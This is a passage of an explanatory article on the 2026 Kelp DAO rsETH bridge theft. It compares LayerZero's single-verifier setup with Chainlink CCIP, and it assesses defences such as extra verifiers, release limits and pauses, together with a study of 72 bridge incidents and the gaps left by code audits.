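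CCIP also relies on outside parties to report what happened on another blockchain. The main difference is that each application on LayerZero chooses which verifiers to use and how many, whereas at least 16 independent node operators check every CCIP route, according to Chainlink (2026). Kelp DAO cannot reduce that number to one, whether by mistake or on someone's advice. An intruder who altered a single operator's servers, as happened in April, would not control the outcome.

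Several risks remain:

- Sixteen operators do not necessarily mean that a forger has to deceive 16. Chainlink's description doesn't give the number that must agree.
- Chainlink says its operators belong to different organizations and use different infrastructure, which reduces the chance that they all read the same false data. That is its own description. The operators are also not all new names. Nethermind, which runs a LayerZero verifier, became a Chainlink node operator in August, The Block (2026) reported.
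- CCIP lets the issuer limit how much value can cross a route in a given period. The limit protects rsETH only if Kelp DAO sets it low enough and guards the key that can change it.
- Many tokens depend on the same system. LayerZero argues that this is the weakness its own design avoids, since a break-in at a shared bridge puts every token on it at risk. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Kelp's freedom to choose its own verifiers is also what made a single-verifier bridge possible.

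Nobody has published a completion date for Kelp's move to Chainlink. Coin360 reported that rsETH bridging resumed in mid-May, first over LayerZero. Later that month, AMBCrypto reported that Kelp's dashboard showed full backing across both LayerZero and Chainlink. Chainlink still described Kelp as "migrating" on 18 August, and in September The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026) reported that Evercrest, Kelp's company, had "begun migrating" the token. The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN* had already said in its summary that Kelp "has migrated", but that seems to have been premature.

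While both bridges operate, Kelp has to secure both. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a November study of bridge thefts, argues that a token whose copies share one backing is only as safe as its weakest deployment. If the two bridges can mint the same rsETH on another network, someone could forge tokens through one and redeem them through the other. The LayerZero bridge should be stronger than it was in April. LayerZero Labs would no longer sign alone for it, so Kelp must have added another verifier or replaced LayerZero Labs.

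### Which other projects left?

Chainlink puts the value moving to CCIP at $15 billion. The largest items on its August list are:

| Project | Value, according to Chainlink |
|---|---|
| BitGo (wrapped bitcoin) | $7.7 billion |
| Mantle | $2.5 billion |
| Kelp DAO | $1.5 billion |
| Lombard | $1 billion |
| Solv Protocol | $700 million |
| Virtuals Protocol | $700 million |
| Re | $475 million |
| Kraken (wrapped bitcoin) | $330 million |

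BitGo accounts for half the total. It also seems to account for most of the growth over the summer, since Francis (2026), in *Chainlink News*, put the total at $7.24 billion on 10 July.

The figures are much larger than the amounts at risk on bridges. Kelp's $1.5 billion is roughly the value of all rsETH, including the tokens that never left Ethereum. The bridged part was worth less than $300 million at April prices. Chainlink also labels several projects' money "migrated" while describing the same projects as still migrating. It mostly calls the old systems "legacy" bridges without naming them, so the list does not prove that all $15 billion came from LayerZero.

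The Wyoming Stable Token Commission, which issues the state's dollar token, moved it from LayerZero to Chainlink's CCIP after a security review. Its executive director, Anthony Apollo, told Chainlink that the review had raised concerns about LayerZero's disclosure practices and operational security.

There is no comparable list of projects that stayed. USDT0, the largest token in Loke's April analysis of single-verifier contracts, is not among the departures Chainlink names. LayerZero said on 8 May that more than $9 billion had crossed its protocol since 19 April, so people were still using it, though some may have been moving tokens out. LayerZero had also said the theft affected 0.36% of the value of assets on the protocol, which implies a total of about $81 billion. By that rough estimate, $15 billion would be a little under a fifth of the total.

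Some projects use both systems. Sky, which issues a dollar token, sends governance decisions between blockchains. ChainSecurity's *Sky SkyLayerZeroGovernanceDVN Audit* describes a design in which Sky accepts a message once any two of three parties approve it: CCIP, a group of LayerZero verifiers, and an account that Sky controls. Taking over one bridge system would not be enough to forge a decision, and Sky could keep working if one system went offline. However, Sky has to pay for and maintain all three.

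### A second independent verifier

A second required verifier with its own data would have blocked the forged message, because it would have found no message 308 on Unichain and would not have signed.

The two verifiers need to be actually independent. Ahmadvand and colleagues check whether verifiers share an organization, an infrastructure account, a data provider or the software that reads the source blockchain. If the two had shared only the outside provider that the attacker flooded, the second might just have stopped signing, which would still have prevented the theft.

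One candidate was Google Cloud's verifier, which LayerZero says has run since September 2023. It is not clear whether the verifier was available for Kelp's Unichain route before the theft.

Each additional verifier charges for its work and is one more service that can go offline. Schmitt explains in *Bringing our LayerZero DVN back up* that the company Brale took its verifier offline on the Sunday night and spent about a week reviewing its data sources and security. Any route that required Brale's signature would have stalled until the verifier came back online or the application replaced it. That delay would have frustrated customers, but it is much better than losing the funds in escrow.

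### Agreement among data sources

A stricter rule at LayerZero Labs could have stopped the forgery even with one verifier. Requiring two sources to agree would not have been enough, because the two altered nodes agreed.

To work, the rule had to require agreement from an outside source and treat a missing response as a refusal, which engineers call "failing closed". LayerZero Labs says it now requires agreement across inside and outside providers, which is the right kind of rule. But it has not published how many sources must agree or what the verifier does when too few respond, and those details determine whether the same flood of traffic would work again.

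The drawback is that an attacker can freeze the bridge by flooding its data providers. Ordinary outages would also stop transfers more often, and the verifier's operator has to pay for more providers. LayerZero's June update says operators of other verifiers will be able to choose how many inside, dedicated outside and shared outside sources must agree. A careless choice could recreate the original weakness, which would be harder to spot because this setting is not on a blockchain.

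### A check on the source network's supply

A rule against transfers larger than the sending network's supply would have rejected the forged message, but only if the supply figure came from a source the attacker had not altered. Such a source could also have shown that the network never sent the message.

The escrow could instead keep its own count of the tokens that leave Ethereum for Unichain and come back. This count needs no outside data and would have been far too small to allow the forged release. But holders can also move rsETH from Arbitrum to Unichain without passing through Ethereum. The count would miss those tokens, so the escrow might block a legitimate withdrawal. Kelp DAO could fix this by sending every transfer through Ethereum, but fees would be higher and waits longer.

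Either version protects quiet routes much better than busy ones. If a network held 30,000 rsETH, a forged message for 29,000 would pass. The check would have stopped this forgery, but an attacker who knew about it would have chosen a smaller amount or another route.

### A limit on the amount released

A release limit works even when everyone has accepted a false message. The contract starts with an allowance, subtracts each release from it, and refills it at a fixed rate. Ahmadvand and colleagues give the maximum loss as:

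*loss ≤ the smaller of V and C + r × t*

Here *V* is the value in the escrow, *C* is the starting allowance, *r* is the refill rate, and *t* is the time until someone stops the bridge.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose Kelp DAO had set a starting allowance of 500 rsETH, refilling at 500 an hour, for all routes together. The escrow would have rejected the real forged message, because 116,500 is far above the allowance. The attacker could have read the limit on the ledger and forged smaller messages instead. If Kelp had paused the bridge 46 minutes after the first release, as it did in April, the most the attacker could have taken is:

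*500 + 500 × 46 ÷ 60 ≈ 883 rsETH*

That is about $2.2 million, less than 1% of the actual loss. If the pause had come after 24 hours, the attacker could have taken up to 12,500 rsETH, or about $31 million. After nearly ten days, the attacker could have emptied the escrow despite the limit.

The 46 minutes may be optimistic, because Kelp was reacting to the loss of almost everything in the escrow and might have taken longer to notice a few hundred missing tokens. The limit also has to cover all the routes together. If each of 20 routes had its own limit, an attacker who could forge messages on all of them could take 20 times as much. CCIP's limits apply to individual routes, so Kelp would have to set each one low enough to keep the total acceptable.

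The hypothetical limit would delay large transfers. Moving 5,000 rsETH to Ethereum would take about nine hours, or longer if other people were using the bridge. Small holders would rarely notice. Everything that Unichain's rsETH contract had sent to Ethereum by late August 2026 could have been sent within the limit in about 61 hours. The limit also requires central control, because somebody must be able to raise it when demand grows. If an attacker gets that person's key, the limit offers no protection.

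### A faster pause

To save the escrow, Kelp DAO would have needed to pause the bridge in the two minutes before the release. Probably only an automated system could have done that, and it would have needed independent access to Unichain's ledger and permission to do so.

A pause soon after the release might still have reduced the damage. Kelp's pause covered the rsETH token as well as the bridge, so if it had come within the first few minutes, it could have frozen some of the stolen tokens before the attacker used them as collateral. The amount saved would have depended on how quickly the attacker reached the lending services.

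Pausing works best with a release limit, which leaves something in the escrow to protect. But whoever can pause the bridge can lock up everyone's tokens, and an automated system could do so on a false alarm. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore rate bridges lower if a pause can last indefinitely without an automatic restart or a way for users to leave. They also prefer a shared account that can act when one signer is missing, since requiring every signature could make a pause too slow.

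### The study of 72 bridge incidents

Ahmadvand and colleagues at the Monad Foundation, which supports the Monad blockchain, tested similar safeguards against past thefts. They built tools for checking the bridges that serve Monad.

The researchers collected 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. AI agents searched hack databases and security firms' reports, a second pass compared the amounts and causes with the original sources, and the researchers verified every entry. They called an incident a code failure if the bridge's code hadn't done what its developers wrote it to do, and otherwise a failure of "security posture", meaning the way people had set up and run the bridge, including its keys, settings and outside servers. Kelp DAO's theft was a posture failure.

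Since 2023, posture failures have caused 88% of the reported losses, or 82% without Kelp DAO, so the finding does not depend on that one theft. Code failures were more frequent, however. The researchers' table lists 25 of them since 2023, compared with 20 posture failures. Over the whole period, code failures also caused greater losses, at $1.93 billion against $1.59 billion, mainly because of large thefts before 2023.

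#### The 105-fold estimate

The researchers built a model of each hacked bridge and replayed the attack with different safeguards switched on. They estimated that their full set of controls would have cut losses 105-fold, from $3.52 billion to $33 million. The result has three parts:

- The controls stop 28 of the 29 posture failures completely.
- A release limit and an emergency stop restrict each of 36 code failures to about $1.04 million, or to the actual loss if that was smaller. These make up almost all of the remaining $33 million.
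- The last posture failure, a hijacked website that cost users $0.2 million, is unaffected because the money never passed through the bridge.

The $1.04 million is an allowance of $1 million plus one hour of refill at $1 million a day, after which the stop takes effect. With that limit and stop alone, Kelp DAO's loss would also have been $1.04 million. Most of the saving comes from restricting how much can leave, since a limit and a stop would have cut losses across all the incidents 28.6-fold, to $123 million, without fixing the weaknesses that let the attackers in.

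The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. With a $5 million allowance and a stop after a day, the reduction is only 18-fold. The $1 million limit is also much stricter than the researchers ask of a large bridge. A bridge can earn their top rating while letting up to 5% of its backing leave in a day, which for Kelp's escrow would have been about $14.6 million. The ratio also covers only stolen money and doesn't account for the harm of making honest customers wait.

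The test is also partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they derived their rules from the same thefts on which they tested them. The replay shows that the rules describe known failures, but not that they would predict new ones. The researchers had no comparison group of unhacked bridges. They also assumed that every control works and that the attacker can't turn it off. Two reviewers who read only the published accounts of the thefts reached the same results as the model in 20 of the 22 cases they checked. This supports the researchers' descriptions of the attacks, but doesn't show that operators would run the controls equally well.

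So the 105-fold figure is best read as an estimate of what strict, reliable controls could have saved in past thefts, assuming no human error. Even the 18-fold figure would have been a large improvement.

### Why audits missed a public setting

Anyone could have seen the 1-of-1 setting on Ethereum's ledger before the theft. When Ahmadvand and colleagues ran their checks on pre-attack data, the single verifier gave Kelp's bridge the lowest possible score. They found the same for 21 of the 29 posture failures, which accounted for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost.

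Code auditors normally review only a particular version of the source code, within an agreed scope. The number of verifiers was a setting outside that code, which Kelp could choose separately for each route and change later. An auditor could therefore approve the code without seeing the setting, and a later change to it would not have made the audit wrong.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compared 23,818 published audit findings from 22 firms with 218 thefts between January 2022 and late March 2026. Logic errors, poor code quality and weak input checks accounted for 37.6% of the findings but only 3.8% of the money lost. Stolen keys and deception of employees or users caused about 44% of the losses but hardly appeared in the audits. Nearly half of the thefts hit projects that had published at least one audit.

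Losses from logic errors may be low partly because auditors find such errors and developers fix them before anyone can exploit them. The mismatch between audit findings and thefts therefore doesn't show that code audits are useless. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, also cautions that the findings and the thefts come from different populations. His data end before the Kelp DAO theft, but that theft fits the mismatch well.

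Runtime Verification suggests listing every party a system trusts and working out what happens if each one fails. Doing this for Kelp's bridge would have shown that deceiving the verifier was enough to empty the escrow. The firm sells this kind of analysis, but a careful employee could have reached the same conclusion using a spreadsheet.

People outside Kelp also had reasons not to look. Almost half of LayerZero's active contracts had a similar setting, so this one did not stand out. Someone who held rsETH on Arbitrum had little reason to inspect the route from Unichain, even though both depended on the same escrow. Continuous monitoring would help because it can alert people when a project reduces the number of verifiers. Monitoring the ledger would have revealed that Kelp relied on one verifier, but not that this verifier would keep signing after its outside data sources stopped responding.
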